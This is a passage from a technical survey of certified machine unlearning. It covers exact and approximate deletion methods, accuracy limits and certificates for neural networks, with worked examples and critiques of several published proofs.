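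Their certificate covers one request, starting from the exact minimum for the full dataset. If the operator keeps that minimum or the noise-free result, the system has a secret state. Since the steps converge even from far away, the operator could instead start the next update from the noisy published weights, keeping only those weights and the retained data, as in Neel and colleagues' strict algorithm. Nobody has yet stated a theorem for this version. This version would also need a fixed number of steps, because otherwise the running time would depend on how badly the model predicted the deleted records.

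### Least squares and nearest neighbours

For least squares, the curvature does not change with the weights, so γ is zero and a Newton update gives exactly the retrained model. Guo and colleagues' method then needs no random term, and β stays at zero.

A cheaper formula works when the total penalty stays the same after a deletion. Let A be the sum of xxᵀ over all inputs plus the fixed penalty matrix. Deleting a record with input x and label y changes the weights to

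w⁻ = w − A⁻¹x·(y − xᵀw)/(1 − xᵀA⁻¹x).

The earlier example fitted a line to three records with inputs 0, 1 and 2 and labels 0, 1 and 5. The deleted record's input vector x is (2, 1), where the 1 is the constant for the intercept. The original model's error on this record is 0.5, A⁻¹x is (1/2, −1/6) and xᵀA⁻¹x is 5/6. Since 0.5/(1 − 5/6) = 3, the formula subtracts 3·(1/2, −1/6) from the weights (2.5, −0.5). This gives (1, 0), the line through the other two records.

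The operator updates the stored inverse by adding (A⁻¹x)(A⁻¹x)ᵀ/(1 − xᵀA⁻¹x). With d weights, this takes on the order of d² operations, compared with d³ for inverting a new matrix. Ginart and colleagues cite another factorisation that also takes on the order of d². The formula does not apply to Guo and colleagues' penalty of λn/2, because deleting a record then changes every diagonal entry of A.

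The new weights and the new inverse depend only on the retained records. As long as the operator overwrites the old values, both the output and the metadata therefore match what retraining would produce, up to rounding errors.

A nearest-neighbour classifier passes even more simply, because its saved state is the training set. If it also uses an index to speed up the search for neighbours, deleting a point may leave the index with a different structure from a freshly built one, and then only the predictions match those of a retrained model.

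### Quantized k-means

Ginart and colleagues' quantized k-means rounds its centres to a grid and keeps them unless a deletion would change one after rounding. They prove that, with the numbers of clusters and iterations treated as constants, m deletions take expected time of the order of m²d^(5/2)/h, where d is the number of features, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and h is the grid spacing.

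The bound on expected deletion time does not depend on the size of the dataset. Removing one of n records moves a centre by an amount proportional to 1/n, so the chance of crossing a grid boundary also falls as 1/n, while retraining time grows with n. The bound on the chance of retraining rises sharply with the number of features. With a million records, five clusters, ten iterations, a spacing of 0.1 and the recommended correction for small clusters, it is 4% for 4 features and 16% for 10. For the 784 pixels of an MNIST image it exceeds 100%, so it is uninformative.

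Their second method, divide-and-conquer k-means, randomly splits the records into groups, clusters each group, and then clusters the resulting centres. The table gives the speedup over ordinary k-means for training once and then handling 1,000 deletions.

| Dataset | Records | Features | Quantized | Divide-and-conquer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Celltype | 12,009 | 10 | 163 | 16 |
| Covtype | 15,120 | 52 | 13 | 13 |
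| MNIST | 60,000 | 784 | 2.2 | 25 |
| Postures | 74,975 | 15 | 64 | 23 |
| Gaussian | 100,000 | 25 | 526 | 34 |
| Botnet | 1,018,298 | 115 | 584 | 71 |

Ginart and colleagues' definition covers the metadata, but their proof for quantized k-means covers only the final centres. Even the centres do not have exactly the same distribution as they would after retraining from scratch, because the algorithm retrains with a new random shift of the grid when the check fails.

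The rounding step alone shows the problem. Suppose a deletion moves a mean from 0.5004 to 0.5, and the grid spacing is 0.01. Retraining would give a rounded value spread evenly between 0.495 and 0.505. The old rounded value is spread evenly between 0.4954 and 0.5054, so it falls within the new range 96% of the time and is kept. In the other 4% of cases, the algorithm draws a new value from the whole new range. A value below 0.4954 can arise only from such a redraw, so its probability is 0.16%, compared with 4% after retraining. The largest difference in probability for any event is about 3.8%, far more than a δ of 10⁻⁵ would permit.

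Retraining with the saved shift fixes this. The shift stays uniformly random because no deletion influences it. If the deleted record was a starting centre, the operator should keep the centres drawn before it and redraw that one and all later ones. For the metadata to match, the algorithm must also rescale each average for the smaller cluster and repeat the stopping test. With these changes, equality would hold for the whole saved state.

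In divide-and-conquer k-means, deletion recomputes every stored centre that depended on the deleted record. The equality with retraining therefore covers the metadata too, provided that deletion requests do not depend on the random groups. Ginart and colleagues note that an intruder who can read the groups and always deletes from the same one breaks this equality. Against quantized k-means, an intruder could keep deleting starting centres and force a full retraining each time.

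### Total-variation stability

*Machine Unlearning via Algorithmic Stability* (Ullah, Mai and colleagues, 2021) gives a general method for reusing an old model while preserving the distribution that retraining would produce. The total-variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. A learner is ρ-TV-stable if adding or removing one record changes its output distribution by at most ρ in this distance.

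A coupling is a way of drawing two random outputs together so that each has its correct distribution. The best coupling makes them identical with probability 1 minus the total-variation distance, which is 0.04 in the rounding example. The operator can keep the old value whenever it is valid for the new mean. Otherwise, the operator must draw a new value from the interval between 0.495 and 0.4954, which lies outside the old distribution's range. This gives exactly the distribution of retraining, and 96% of deletions leave the value unchanged. Ullah and colleagues treat quantized k-means as a special case of this framework.

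They require the joint distribution of model and metadata to equal the one retraining would produce. They argue that in unlearning, the curator who holds the data is the nearest thing to an adversary, because people who withdraw their data want the curator to have as little control as possible. The whole state should therefore match. In differential privacy, by contrast, the adversary is an outside analyst, and the curator may keep some information secret.

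Their simpler learner is gradient descent on small random batches, and it saves every batch, gradient and set of weights. To delete a record, the operator looks for it in the saved batches. If it never appears, nothing changes. Otherwise, the operator returns to the first batch that contains it and trains again from there. A batch that does not contain the record has the same distribution as a batch drawn from the retained data, so keeping the earlier batches causes no distortion. The saved gradients and weights are computed from the batches, so the full saved state has the same distribution as it would after retraining on the retained data.

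With T steps and batches of b records from a dataset of n, the chance of having to recompute is at most Tb/n. For a million records, 1,000 steps and batches of 100, the bound is 10%, but that training run uses at most a tenth of the data. One full pass would raise the bound to 100%, and people usually train for several passes.

A second learner adds Gaussian noise to every gradient, which lets the operator keep many steps that used the deleted record. For each such step, the operator replaces the record in the batch with another chosen at random and computes the new gradient. The operator then keeps the saved noisy gradient with probability equal to its density under the new gradient divided by its density under the old one, capped at 1. At the first rejection, the operator reflects the noisy gradient through the midpoint between the old and new gradients and retrains from there. The accepted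 and reflected values together have exactly the distribution that retraining would give.

As printed, however, this algorithm does not satisfy its own definition. After accepting a step, it saves the new batch and gradient but keeps the old noise vector. In a freshly trained system, the saved gradient and noise add up to the step the weights took. After a deletion they no longer do, and the gap is the deleted record's gradient minus its replacement's, divided by the batch size. A thief could try each record in the batch as the replacement and so narrow the deleted record's gradient down to a few candidates. The operator can repair this by saving the old noise plus the old gradient minus the new gradient, which extends the equality with retraining to the metadata.

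Both learners guarantee exact deletion but not a fixed running time. The method of Neel and colleagues guarantees the running time, but its deletion is approximate, with a small ε. *From Adaptive Query Release to Machine Unlearning* (2023) extends the framework and achieves better accuracy at the same rate of recomputation.

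## What a certificate costs in accuracy

A deletion can make a model less accurate for two reasons. There is less data to learn from, and the noise added to certify the deletion moves the weights away from their best values. Retraining loses accuracy only from having less data. In this section, n is the number of records before the deletion, m is the number of deleted records, and d is the number of weights.

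### How many records can leave

Sekhari and colleagues define deletion capacity as the number of records that can be deleted before the expected excess risk exceeds 0.01. They give a capacity of order n/d^(1/4) for their Newton update and n/d^(1/2) for a differentially private learner that ignores deletion requests. With n = 1,000,000 records and d = 10,000 weights, that is about 100,000 deletions against 10,000, ignoring constants.

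Both exponents of d come from the length of the noise vector. Noise with standard deviation σ on each of d weights has a squared length of about dσ², and for a smooth loss the excess risk grows with the squared length. In a differentially private learner, the noise has to mask the full effect of m records, which is proportional to m/n. Since σ scales with that effect, the noise adds a risk proportional to dm²/n², and at a fixed level of added risk, m can grow in proportion to n/√d. After a Newton update, the noise only has to mask the update's error, which is proportional to m²/n². The added risk is then proportional to dm⁴/n⁴, so m can grow in proportion to n/d^(1/4).

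*Tight Bounds for Machine Unlearning via Differential Privacy* (Huang and Canonne, 2023) closed the remaining gap between the upper and lower bounds for the private learner, so a better analysis cannot remove the learner's dependence on d. Heinzler and colleagues cite it for the broader limit that, in the worst case, an unlearner that stores only the model cannot fundamentally improve on differential privacy.

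In *The Utility and Complexity of In- and Out-of-Distribution Machine Unlearning*, Allouah, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) removed the dependence on dimension for unlearners that can read the retained data. Like Neel and colleagues' algorithm, their unlearner runs an optimiser from the old model and then adds Gaussian noise. To keep the excess risk below a level α, they set the variance of the noise on each weight in proportion to α/d, where d is the number of weights, so the total squared length of the noise does not grow with d. Smaller noise can hide only a smaller gap, so the optimiser has to get closer to the minimum, but the number of extra gradient descent steps this takes grows only as log d.

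The resulting deletion capacity is on the order of n√α, or about a tenth of the data at α = 0.01. No unlearner can exceed this order, because deletions can distort the remaining data, as in the earlier coin-tossing example.

### A gap in the proof

*Near-Optimal Machine Unlearning Utility for Smooth Strongly Convex Losses* (Regehr, Kamath and Lowy, 2026) explains and repairs a mistake in the published proof of this capacity. The proof has to show that a small loss on the retained data implies a small loss on new data. It compares the unlearned model with the model that minimises the loss on the sample, and it assumes that the slope of the expected loss on new data is zero at that minimiser. The slope is zero at the minimiser for the whole population, which the sample's minimiser almost never matches exactly.

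Suppose the true mean of a population is 0.5, the sample mean is 0.48 and the unlearned estimate is 0.47. If the loss is half the squared error, moving from 0.48 to 0.47 raises the expected loss by 0.00025. The flawed step includes only half the squared distance between the two estimates, which is 0.00005.

Allouah and colleagues have since corrected the proof. The constants in the bounds grew by at most a factor of two, and the order n√α did not change. The published bound required the loss to be both strongly convex and Lipschitz over all possible weights, which is impossible. The corrected bound applies the Lipschitz condition only to the part of the loss that depends on the data, so it allows a quadratic penalty. The mistake affected only the accuracy bound, not the proof of the certificate.

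### Forget sets unlike the retained data

The capacity of n√α applies when all the records come from the population that the model will be used on, even if an adversary chooses which ones to delete. People also delete records that never belonged to that population, such as corrupted or mistyped ones. Removing these need not harm accuracy, but it can take a long time.

Allouah and colleagues prove that a single outlier can place the old model arbitrarily far from the new minimum. Suppose 999 numbers average 0.5 and someone enters a 1,000th number as 1,000,000. The mean becomes about 1,000, and deleting the entry makes the target 0.5 again. If each step halves the distance to the target, unlearning from the old mean takes 11 more steps than retraining from zero, so retraining would be faster.

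Their remedy is to change how the model is trained. At each step, the learner sorts the records' gradients separately for each weight, drops the f largest and the f smallest, and averages the rest, where f is the number of deletions to prepare for. The mistyped record then has little effect on the trained model, so the unlearner starts close to its target. Unlearning time now depends on how well a model can fit the retained data and no longer on what the deleted records contained. In a regression on 1,000 synthetic records, unlearning could take ten times as long after ordinary training as after this robust training.

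The guarantee requires f to be at most a third of the data, and less when the loss has very uneven curvature. The limit is 27% of the records if the largest curvature is ten times the smallest, and 2.4% if it is a hundred times the smallest. The operator also has to choose how much to trim before knowing who will request deletion.

### The best achievable accuracy

Deletion capacity treats accuracy as a threshold. Regehr and colleagues instead ask for the smallest excess risk that any (ε, δ)-certified unlearner can guarantee after up to m deletions. They let the unlearner store the entire dataset and use any amount of computation, and they use Sekhari and colleagues' reference, the same unlearner with an empty request. For smooth, strongly convex and Lipschitz losses, the answer is of the order of

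1/n + (m/n)²·e^(−2ε/(d+2)).

The upper and lower bounds differ by at most a constant times the condition number, the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest. For estimating a mean, they differ only by a constant.

The 1/n term is the ordinary error from learning from a sample, and the other term is the penalty for deletions. Without the exponential factor, the second term is the penalty for retraining, which earlier work had not calculated. Removing m records can move the minimum by an amount proportional to m/n, and the excess risk grows with the square of that distance. The penalty exceeds the sampling error once m is larger than √n, which is 1,000 records when n is one million.

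The table compares the methods for a million records, 10,000 deletions, 100 weights, ε = 1 and δ = 0. It leaves out constants and logarithms. The sampling error is 0.000001 in every row.

| Method | Penalty for deletions | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Differentially private training, requests ignored | d²m²/(ε²n²) | 1 |
| Newton update (Sekhari and colleagues) | m²/n² + d²m⁴/(ε²n⁴) | 0.0002 |
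| Retraining | m²/n² | 0.0001 |
| Optimiser started from the old model (Allouah and colleagues) | m²/n² | 0.0001 |
| Best possible | (m²/n²)·e^(−2ε/(d+2)) | 0.000098 |

The Newton update row uses a sharper analysis by Regehr and colleagues. The original analysis had a term proportional to m/n, which would be 0.01 here.

An approximate certificate can improve on retraining by at most the exponential factor. At ε = 10, this factor is about 0.98 for a model with 1,000 weights and about 0.19 for a model with 10. Retraining is therefore statistically optimal, up to constants, until ε is about as large as the number of weights. For any model with more than a few weights, a certificate at a useful ε can save computation but cannot noticeably improve accuracy.

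### Why no unlearner can do better

The proof of the lower bound uses many datasets that become identical after a deletion. Nearly all the records in each dataset are zero vectors, and the rest, a fraction m/(5n) on average, are copies of some vector v. The true mean is therefore (m/(5n))v. With probability at least 1 − 2^(−m), at most m records are copies of v, so one request can delete them all and leave only zeros, whatever v was.

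The certificate now ties the unlearned model for every v to a single reference, the model for a dataset of zeros. To be accurate, the unlearned model must be near the mean for its own v with probability at least ¾, so the reference must be near each of these means with probability at least about ¾·e^(−ε). But the reference must also be accurate, which requires it to be close to zero. Because the number of well-separated means grows exponentially with d, the reference cannot satisfy both conditions unless ε is comparable to d. Otherwise, the unlearner must have a larger error.

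In this argument, δ only reduces the three-quarters slightly, and the theorem holds for any δ up to 1/5. Allowing a positive δ therefore doesn't meaningfully improve the best achievable accuracy. In differential privacy, by contrast, a positive δ makes many statistical tasks much easier. A positive δ can still help a particular unlearner, such as the Newton update, where Gaussian noise replaces d² in the penalty with d·log(1/δ).

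The bound constrains how the penalty scales more tightly than it constrains the penalty's size. The constant in the proof is about one ten-millionth, so a large constant-factor improvement on retraining remains possible in principle.

### Core-swap

Regehr and colleagues reach the optimal rate with an algorithm they call core-swap. It first computes two models, one fit to the full dataset and one fit to the retained data. Let r be the greatest possible distance between them. The algorithm then draws its output from one of two balls.

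- The wide ball has radius r + τ and its centre is always the retained-data model. The algorithm draws from it with a small probability η.
- The core is a smaller ball of radius τ, and the algorithm draws from it the rest of the time. After a real deletion request, its centre is the full-data model. After an empty request, its centre is the retained-data model.

A deletion request therefore changes only the position of the core. Since the two models are at most r apart, the wide ball contains the core in either position. Every model that the unlearner might release could also come from the reference, though perhaps rarely. Inside one core and outside the other, the two probability densities differ by a factor of

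1 + (1/η − 1)·((r + τ)/τ)^d.

Everywhere else they are equal. The algorithm sets η so that this factor is exactly e^ε, which gives a certificate with δ = 0. It sets τ to the smaller of r and 2r·e^(−ε/(d+2)), so the core shrinks as ε grows.

If the model has only one weight, the balls are intervals. Suppose that weight is the mean of 1,000 numbers between 0 and 1, and deleting 100 of them lowers it from 0.50 to 0.45. Deleting any 100 of the numbers can move the mean by at most 0.1, so r = 0.1. At ε = 6, τ is 0.027 and η is 1.2%.

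| Run | Core, used 98.8% of the time | Wide interval, used 1.2% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Real request | 0.473 to 0.527 | 0.323 to 0.577 |
| Empty request on the retained numbers | 0.423 to 0.477 | 0.323 to 0.577 |

The real request usually produces a value close to 0.50, the mean that includes the deleted numbers. This is more accurate than 0.45 if the 1,000 numbers were a fair sample and the deleted ones were mostly high. But an observer who labels a release "unlearned" whenever its value is between 0.477 and 0.527 will correctly identify about 92% of unlearned releases and mislabel 0.2% of retrained ones. Given the 900 retained numbers, the same observer can also estimate the average of the 100 deleted numbers, which was 0.95, to within about 0.27.

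In general, where the certificate permits better accuracy than retraining, core-swap achieves it by returning a model near the one trained on the deleted data. It first retrains on the retained data, so it saves no computation, and then usually discards the result. The ε this requires is so large that almost nothing is hidden. Halving the retraining penalty requires an ε of about 4 for a model with 10 weights and 347 for one with 1,000. At ε = 347, some outcomes can be more than 10¹⁵⁰ times as likely after unlearning as after retraining.

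The constants also cancel much of the gain at moderate ε. For 10 weights and ε = 10, where the exponential factor is 0.19, the core's radius is still 0.87r. The mean squared distance between the output and the full-data model can reach 0.92r², compared with at most r² for retraining. With an empty request, ordinary training would return the best fit exactly, while core-swap returns a model whose mean squared distance from it is 0.83r².

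Regehr and colleagues require accuracy both after a deletion and when the deletion request is empty. Earlier work, including that of Sekhari and colleagues, measured it only after a deletion. Under that weaker requirement, the best factor becomes e^(−2ε/d). When the dataset is smaller than n and the request is empty, the algorithm that achieves this factor deliberately draws its output from the whole wide ball, so that a model close to the original does not stand out against the reference. Regehr and colleagues call this contrary to the spirit of unlearning.

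### Noise for the data that remains

If retraining is the practical limit, the remaining question is how close a fast unlearner can get to it. Most certified unlearners add enough noise to cover the worst possible dataset. Heinzler and colleagues show that the noise only has to cover changes around the data the operator retains.

Let f(S) be the algorithm's noise-free result on a dataset S. The retain sensitivity at a retain set R is the largest distance between f(R ∪ Z) and f(R), where Z can be any set of up to m extra records. If the algorithm updates the model to remove Z before adding noise, f(R ∪ Z) is the result after that update. The maximum covers every possible forget set, so the noise level reveals nothing about the actual one.

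This is enough because the usual Gaussian formula applies. The unlearner can obtain R by removing the deleted records from the dataset, so it can calculate the same noise level σ(R) as a system retrained on R. By definition, their noise-free results differ by at most the retain sensitivity. Both releases are therefore Gaussian with the same standard deviation and with means at most that far apart, as the formula requires.

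A median can need much less noise when the noise is set from the retained data rather than for the worst case. For numbers between 0 and 1, adding one record can move the median by 0.5. For example, the median of 501 zeros and 500 ones is 0, and adding another 1 moves it to 0.5. At ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the noise needs a standard deviation of about 4.9 times the possible shift, or 2.5, which makes the published median useless. If the operator instead retains 999 numbers spaced evenly from 0.001 to 0.999, one extra record can move the median only from 0.5 to 0.4995 or 0.5005, so a standard deviation of 0.0025 is enough.

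Differential privacy cannot use this shortcut, because it compares datasets that would have different noise levels. With 502 zeros and 500 ones, one extra record cannot move the median, so no noise is added and the release is exactly 0. With 501 zeros and 500 ones, the noise has a standard deviation of 2.5, and the release is almost never exactly 0. The two datasets differ in one record, yet an observer can almost always tell them apart by checking whether the release is exactly 0. Certified unlearning never makes this comparison, since both sides of its inequality have the same retain set.

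The saving thus reduces protection for people whose records are retained. Heinzler and colleagues acknowledge that certified unlearning need not protect those records. The approach has an advantage under the strict view of the saved state, because the noise level depends only on R and a stored copy of it therefore matches what a retrained system would hold.

The reduction in noise depends on the data. Heinzler and colleagues also studied the smallest total weight of connections needed to link a set of points. Adding a connection can lower this total by replacing a heavier one. The worst-case sensitivity depends on the heaviest connection possible, while the retain sensitivity depends on the heaviest one that a new connection could replace. In a Bitcoin trust network, where weights run from 1 to 21, the two were nearly equal. In a network of migration within Austria, where the median weight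 is 2 and the largest is 28,010, the retain sensitivity was orders of magnitude smaller.

### Measured savings for gradient descent and Newton updates

For a model trained by minimising a loss, the bound on how far deleting m records can move the minimum depends on the curvature of the loss. The worst-case bound uses only λ, the curvature guaranteed by the penalty on large weights. The retained records usually add more curvature, and using the total, λ_R, lowers the bound by a factor of λ_R/λ.

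Higher curvature helps Neel and colleagues' gradient descent in two ways, because the descent starts closer to the new minimum and each step removes more of the remaining distance. It helps the Newton update more, because that update's error bound scales with the inverse cube of the curvature, so the noise falls by a factor of (λ_R/λ)³.

Heinzler and colleagues used random projection to reduce the MNIST digits to a few features. The curvatures they report allow a calculation for logistic regression with λ = 0.0001 and inputs and weight vectors of length at most 1.

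| Data | λ_R/λ | Reduction in Newton noise |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 15 features | 50 | 130,000 times |
| MNIST, 25 features | 26 | 17,000 times |
| California incomes | 10 | 1,100 times |
| Wine quality | 2.4 | 13 times |
| MNIST, 50 features | 1.4 | 2.7 times |

For MNIST with 15 features, the same formulas give gradient descent about 2,600 times less noise after 100 steps. These are ratios of proven bounds, so the true sensitivities may differ by less. In the Newton experiments, the weight vectors could also be longer than 1, which reduces λ_R.

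The measured ratios followed the same pattern. They were largest for small penalties, with gaps of several orders of magnitude, and for the Newton update they were roughly the cube of those for the minimum. Heinzler and colleagues then measured accuracy at ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁹ on separating the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. With small penalties, worst-case noise ruined the classifiers, but noise set by retain sensitivity often left them nearly as accurate as retrained ones. Small penalties often give the most accurate retrained models, so an operator who can certify only heavily penalised models loses accuracy even before anyone requests a deletion.

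Some models need no update. If the retain sensitivity is a fiftieth of the worst-case sensitivity, a model with enough noise for differential privacy at ε = 1 already satisfies an unlearning certificate for ten deletions at ε = 0.2. The operator can leave the model in place, so an attacker gets no second release to compare with the first.

All of this assumes that the unlearner has access to the retained data. Radić and colleagues prove limits on how accurately an unlearner can match retraining without access to that data. In the earlier threshold example, where the unlearner cannot determine whether the right answer is 7 or 9, any fixed answer is wrong by at least 1 for one of the two datasets. Heinzler and colleagues leave open how to compute retain sensitivity with less computation than full retraining.

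The benefit disappears when the data has almost no variation in some direction, because the loss then has almost no curvature there beyond what the penalty adds. With 50 features, a squared-error loss and a small penalty, even the reduced noise prevented gradient descent from matching retraining within 1,000 steps. With MNIST's original 784 pixels, the loss's smallest curvature is close to zero, so the experiments needed the projections.

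## Whether neural networks can be certified

The certificates for convex models depend on the curvature of the loss, but a neural network's loss may be flat in some directions and curve downwards in others. According to *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, only a handful of recent methods give certificates for non-convex losses. Four notable approaches are fine-tuning with noise, rewinding to an earlier checkpoint, adding noise throughout training, and adapting the Newton update to deep networks.

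### Why the convex proofs fail

The proofs for strongly convex losses assume a single minimum that moves only slightly when one record leaves. A model with one weight, θ, shows what happens without that assumption. Suppose the loss on a record x is

¼(θ² − 1)² − xθ.

The first term has two minima, at −1 and 1, and a local maximum at 0. The dataset has 1,000 records whose values add up to 0.5, and one of those values is 1. Training starts at 0, where the data make the loss slope slightly down to the right, so gradient descent ends near 1. Without the record whose value is 1, the remaining values add up to −0.5 and training ends near −1.

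Deleting one record therefore moves the result by 2. A larger dataset may not help, because a million records that add up to 0.5 would behave the same way. Hiding a gap of 2 at ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵ takes noise with a standard deviation of about 7.5, which is far larger than a weight of size 1. Continuing gradient descent from the old model does not close the gap either. On the retained data, the old model moves from 1.00025 to 0.99975 and stops there, because that point is a local minimum.

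### Noisy fine-tuning on the retain set

Koloskova and colleagues force any two models close together, so they do not need to know where training ends. Their method first shrinks the trained weight vector to length C₀ if it is longer. It then takes T gradient steps on random batches of retained data. Each step clips the gradient to length at most C₁, pulls the weights towards zero with strength λ, and adds fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every weight. Ordinary training on the retained data then continues without clipping or noise.

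The proof compares a run that starts from the original model with one that starts from a retrained model. After the initial shrinking, the two are at most 2C₀ apart. In a step of size η, the pull towards zero multiplies the gap by 1 − ηλ, and the two clipped gradients can widen it by at most 2ηC₁. This is true for any loss, because clipping limits the gradient regardless of the loss's shape. The noise in each step hides part of the gap, and the proof adds up the Rényi divergence that this costs. Without the pull towards zero, the certificate holds if

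σ² = 9·log(1/δ)·(C₀ + ηC₁T)² / (ε²T).

With C₀ = C₁ = 1, η = 0.01, ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, a single step requires σ of about 10.3. Using 100 steps reduces this to 2.0 per step, but the 100 independent draws add up to noise with a standard deviation of about 20, twice that of the single step. Spreading the noise over more steps never lowers the total. It only lets the gradient steps repair some of the damage along the way, but clipping keeps those steps short. At ε = 1 in a network with 20,000 weights, the proof requires a final noise vector about 1,000 times as long as the surviving part of the old model and all the gradient steps combined.

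A second version shrinks the weights to length C₂ at every step instead of clipping the gradient. Each noisy step then multiplies δ by a fixed factor. When σ = 2C₂ and ε = 1, the factor is about 0.13, so six steps reduce δ from 1 to below 10⁻⁵.

### Accuracy and computation against retraining

Koloskova and colleagues tested a network with about 4,000 weights on MNIST and one with 20,000 on CIFAR-10. They deleted a random 10% of the data and set ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵. The table shows how many passes over the CIFAR-10 data each method needed to reach a given accuracy. The single dose of noise is the baseline described earlier, which shrinks the weights, adds noise once and then trains normally.

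| Target accuracy | Retraining | Single dose of noise | Gradient clipping | Weight shrinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| 40% | 18 | 12 | 10 | 10 |
| 50% | 30 | 25 | 23 | 24 |

The noise levels listed in the paper's appendix are too small for the stated certificate. For gradient clipping, the noise left in each weight after the noisy steps is 0.71 times the largest possible gap between the two runs, but ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵ require about 3.7 times the gap. The listed values match an intermediate formula in the proof that does not contain δ. The paper's theorem gives them an ε of about 6.6 at δ = 10⁻⁵, or a δ of about 0.29 at ε = 1. The same calculation gives an ε of about 1.8 for the results labelled ε = 0.1, whose accuracy the paper describes as significantly worse. For weight shrinking on CIFAR-10, the listed settings give a δ of about 0.02 to 0.05, unless the runs began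 with extra noise that the appendix does not list.

It is also doubtful that the savings come from the old model. The single-dose method usually shrank the CIFAR-10 weight vector to a length of 0.1, then added noise with a standard deviation of 0.97 to each weight. If the operator had added the same noise to all zeros instead, the chance of any outcome, such as reaching 40% accuracy within 12 passes, would have differed by at most about 4 percentage points. Starting from pure noise would therefore have beaten retraining almost as often. The savings may come from the scale of the starting weights or the learning rate.

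In another run, Koloskova and colleagues took 30 noisy steps that each halved the weights, and accuracy then recovered within about one pass over the data. They infer that the model had kept useful information. But 30 halvings shrink the original weights to about a billionth of their size, and the gradient steps that might have preserved information were tiny compared with the noise. A fair test would compare this recovery with training from random weights of the same scale.

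### A limit on certificates that cover every starting point

In *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning*, Polina Dolgova and Sebastian Stich generalize this doubt. The proof for noisy fine-tuning covers every starting point, including random weights. Suppose that unlearning from the trained model misses its accuracy target in 1% of runs. At ε = 1, the same procedure started from random weights misses it in at most about 2.7% of runs. So if unlearning is much faster than retraining, running it from random weights is also a much faster way to retrain.

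Dolgova and Stich call this a structural tension rather than a strict impossibility, because reaching the target slightly less reliably might take far less training. The argument applies to any method whose number of steps is fixed in advance and whose guarantee doesn't depend on how the starting model was trained. A method can avoid it only by relying on the original and retrained models being close, which is hard to prove for a neural network.

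Another way around the problem is to pretrain on public data. Koloskova and colleagues trained ResNet-18, an image network with about 11 million weights, on public images, then froze everything except a new three-layer head of roughly 20,000 weights. The certificate covers the whole network because the frozen part never used the private data. On CIFAR-10, their method reached 85% accuracy in 9 passes, about 10% faster than retraining the head. On the harder CIFAR-100, it reached 60% in 32 passes, compared with 34 for retraining. These runs used the same undersized noise.

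The paper also compares the method with differentially private training, which doesn't require convexity either but needs more noise for each additional deletion. Differentially private training never exceeded 20% accuracy on CIFAR-100 within 50 passes, even with ε = 50 and a forget set of only 0.5% of the data.

### What noisy fine-tuning keeps

Noisy fine-tuning needs only the current weights and the retain set. Because the proof holds for any starting point, the operator can discard the original model after the first deletion and process the next deletion from the released weights, and ε does not grow with the number of deletions. With enough noise, the method gives a full-state certificate.

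The noisy steps have to use plain gradient descent without momentum, because a momentum buffer left over from the original training would carry old gradients past the noise. The operator can use momentum in the ordinary training that follows if the buffer starts empty.

### Larger networks with an estimated distance

Noisy fine-tuning does much worse on larger networks. When Dolgova and Stich applied it to ViT-Tiny, a small image transformer, on CIFAR-10, test accuracy fell from 88% to below 20% and did not recover in 300 steps of further training. They also show that this method of proof requires a minimum amount of noise per step, no matter how many steps the operator takes.

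Their alternative divides the weights into blocks, for instance four, and adds noise to one block at a time while the others stay fixed. The blocks split the same total Rényi budget equally. Each weight gets no less noise than before, but only part of the network is disturbed at once, and training on later blocks can compensate for damage to earlier ones.

They also replace the worst-case gap of 2C₀ with an estimate of the distance between the original and retrained models. To estimate it, they train ten pairs of models with the same starting weights, random seeds and data order, where one model in each pair is trained without the deleted data. They use a cautious value, such as a high quantile of the measured distances.

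With these changes, they tested a network with 4.36 million weights on MNIST and both ResNet-18 and ViT-Tiny on CIFAR-10. When they removed one of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, their method reached 83.4% test accuracy in 0.85 minutes. Retraining reached 86.1% in 46 minutes.

The certificate holds only if the true distance is below the estimate, and the probability that it isn't counts towards δ. Ten pairs are far too few to show that this probability is small. Even if all ten distances fall below the chosen value, the data are still compatible with a failure rate of 26% at 95% confidence. Supporting a rate of 10⁻⁵ would take about 300,000 pairs without a failure. Dolgova and Stich state the distance as a condition and show how to recalculate ε for a finished run if the estimate proves too low. They also say that a different kind of deletion request needs a new estimate. In the two-valley example,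 deleting most records would change nothing, so ten random deletions could easily miss the one that moves the model to the other side.

### Rewinding to an earlier checkpoint

*Rewind-to-Delete* (Mu and Klabjan, 2024) introduced the rewinding method, described earlier for convex losses, to handle non-convex losses. The operator starts from a saved checkpoint, repeats the last K of T training steps on the retain set, and adds noise once. The reference is the learner run on the retain set, with the same noise added at the end. The theorem covers full-batch gradient descent when each record's gradient has length at most G and changes by at most L times the distance the weights move.

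In the two-valley example with a step size of 0.1, the operator has to go back almost to the start of training. Near the ridge, each step multiplies the model's distance from the ridge by about 1.1. Gradient descent on the retained data reaches the left-hand valley only if it restarts from one of the first seven steps. By step 8 the weight is only about 0.0006, but the model is already far enough to the right that it stays there.

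The general bound has the same pattern. While one run trains on all n records and the other lacks the m deleted ones, each step adds a small difference between them. The loss may curve downwards, so each step can also multiply the existing gap by up to 1 + ηL. This multiplication continues after the rewind, even though both runs then use the same data. The required noise is

σ = 2mG·h(K)·√(2 log(1.25/δ)) / (Lnε), with

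h(K) = ((1 + ηLn/(n − m))^(T−K) − 1)·(1 + ηL)^K.

The table uses G = L = 1, η = 0.1, T = 100, n = 100,000, ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, with one deleted record.

| Steps repeated, K | Noise, σ |
|---|---|
| 50 | 1.32 |
| 90 | 0.82 |
| 99 | 0.12 |
| 100 (full retraining) | 0 |

Repeating half the steps hardly reduces the noise, σ, from 1.34 without rewinding. Longer training requires far more noise. With 200 steps and a rewind to the halfway point, σ is about 18,000.

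The theorem does not cover training on random batches. In the proof of Mu and Klabjan's later stochastic version, the two runs draw the same batches as often as possible. If the proof bounds the average squared distance between the runs, the noise grows by a factor of 1/√δ, about 316 at δ = 10⁻⁵, instead of the 1/δ mentioned earlier. For non-convex losses, Mu and Klabjan recommend rewinding over continuing from the final model, which may be stuck at a stationary point, as in the two-valley example.

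### The rewinding experiments

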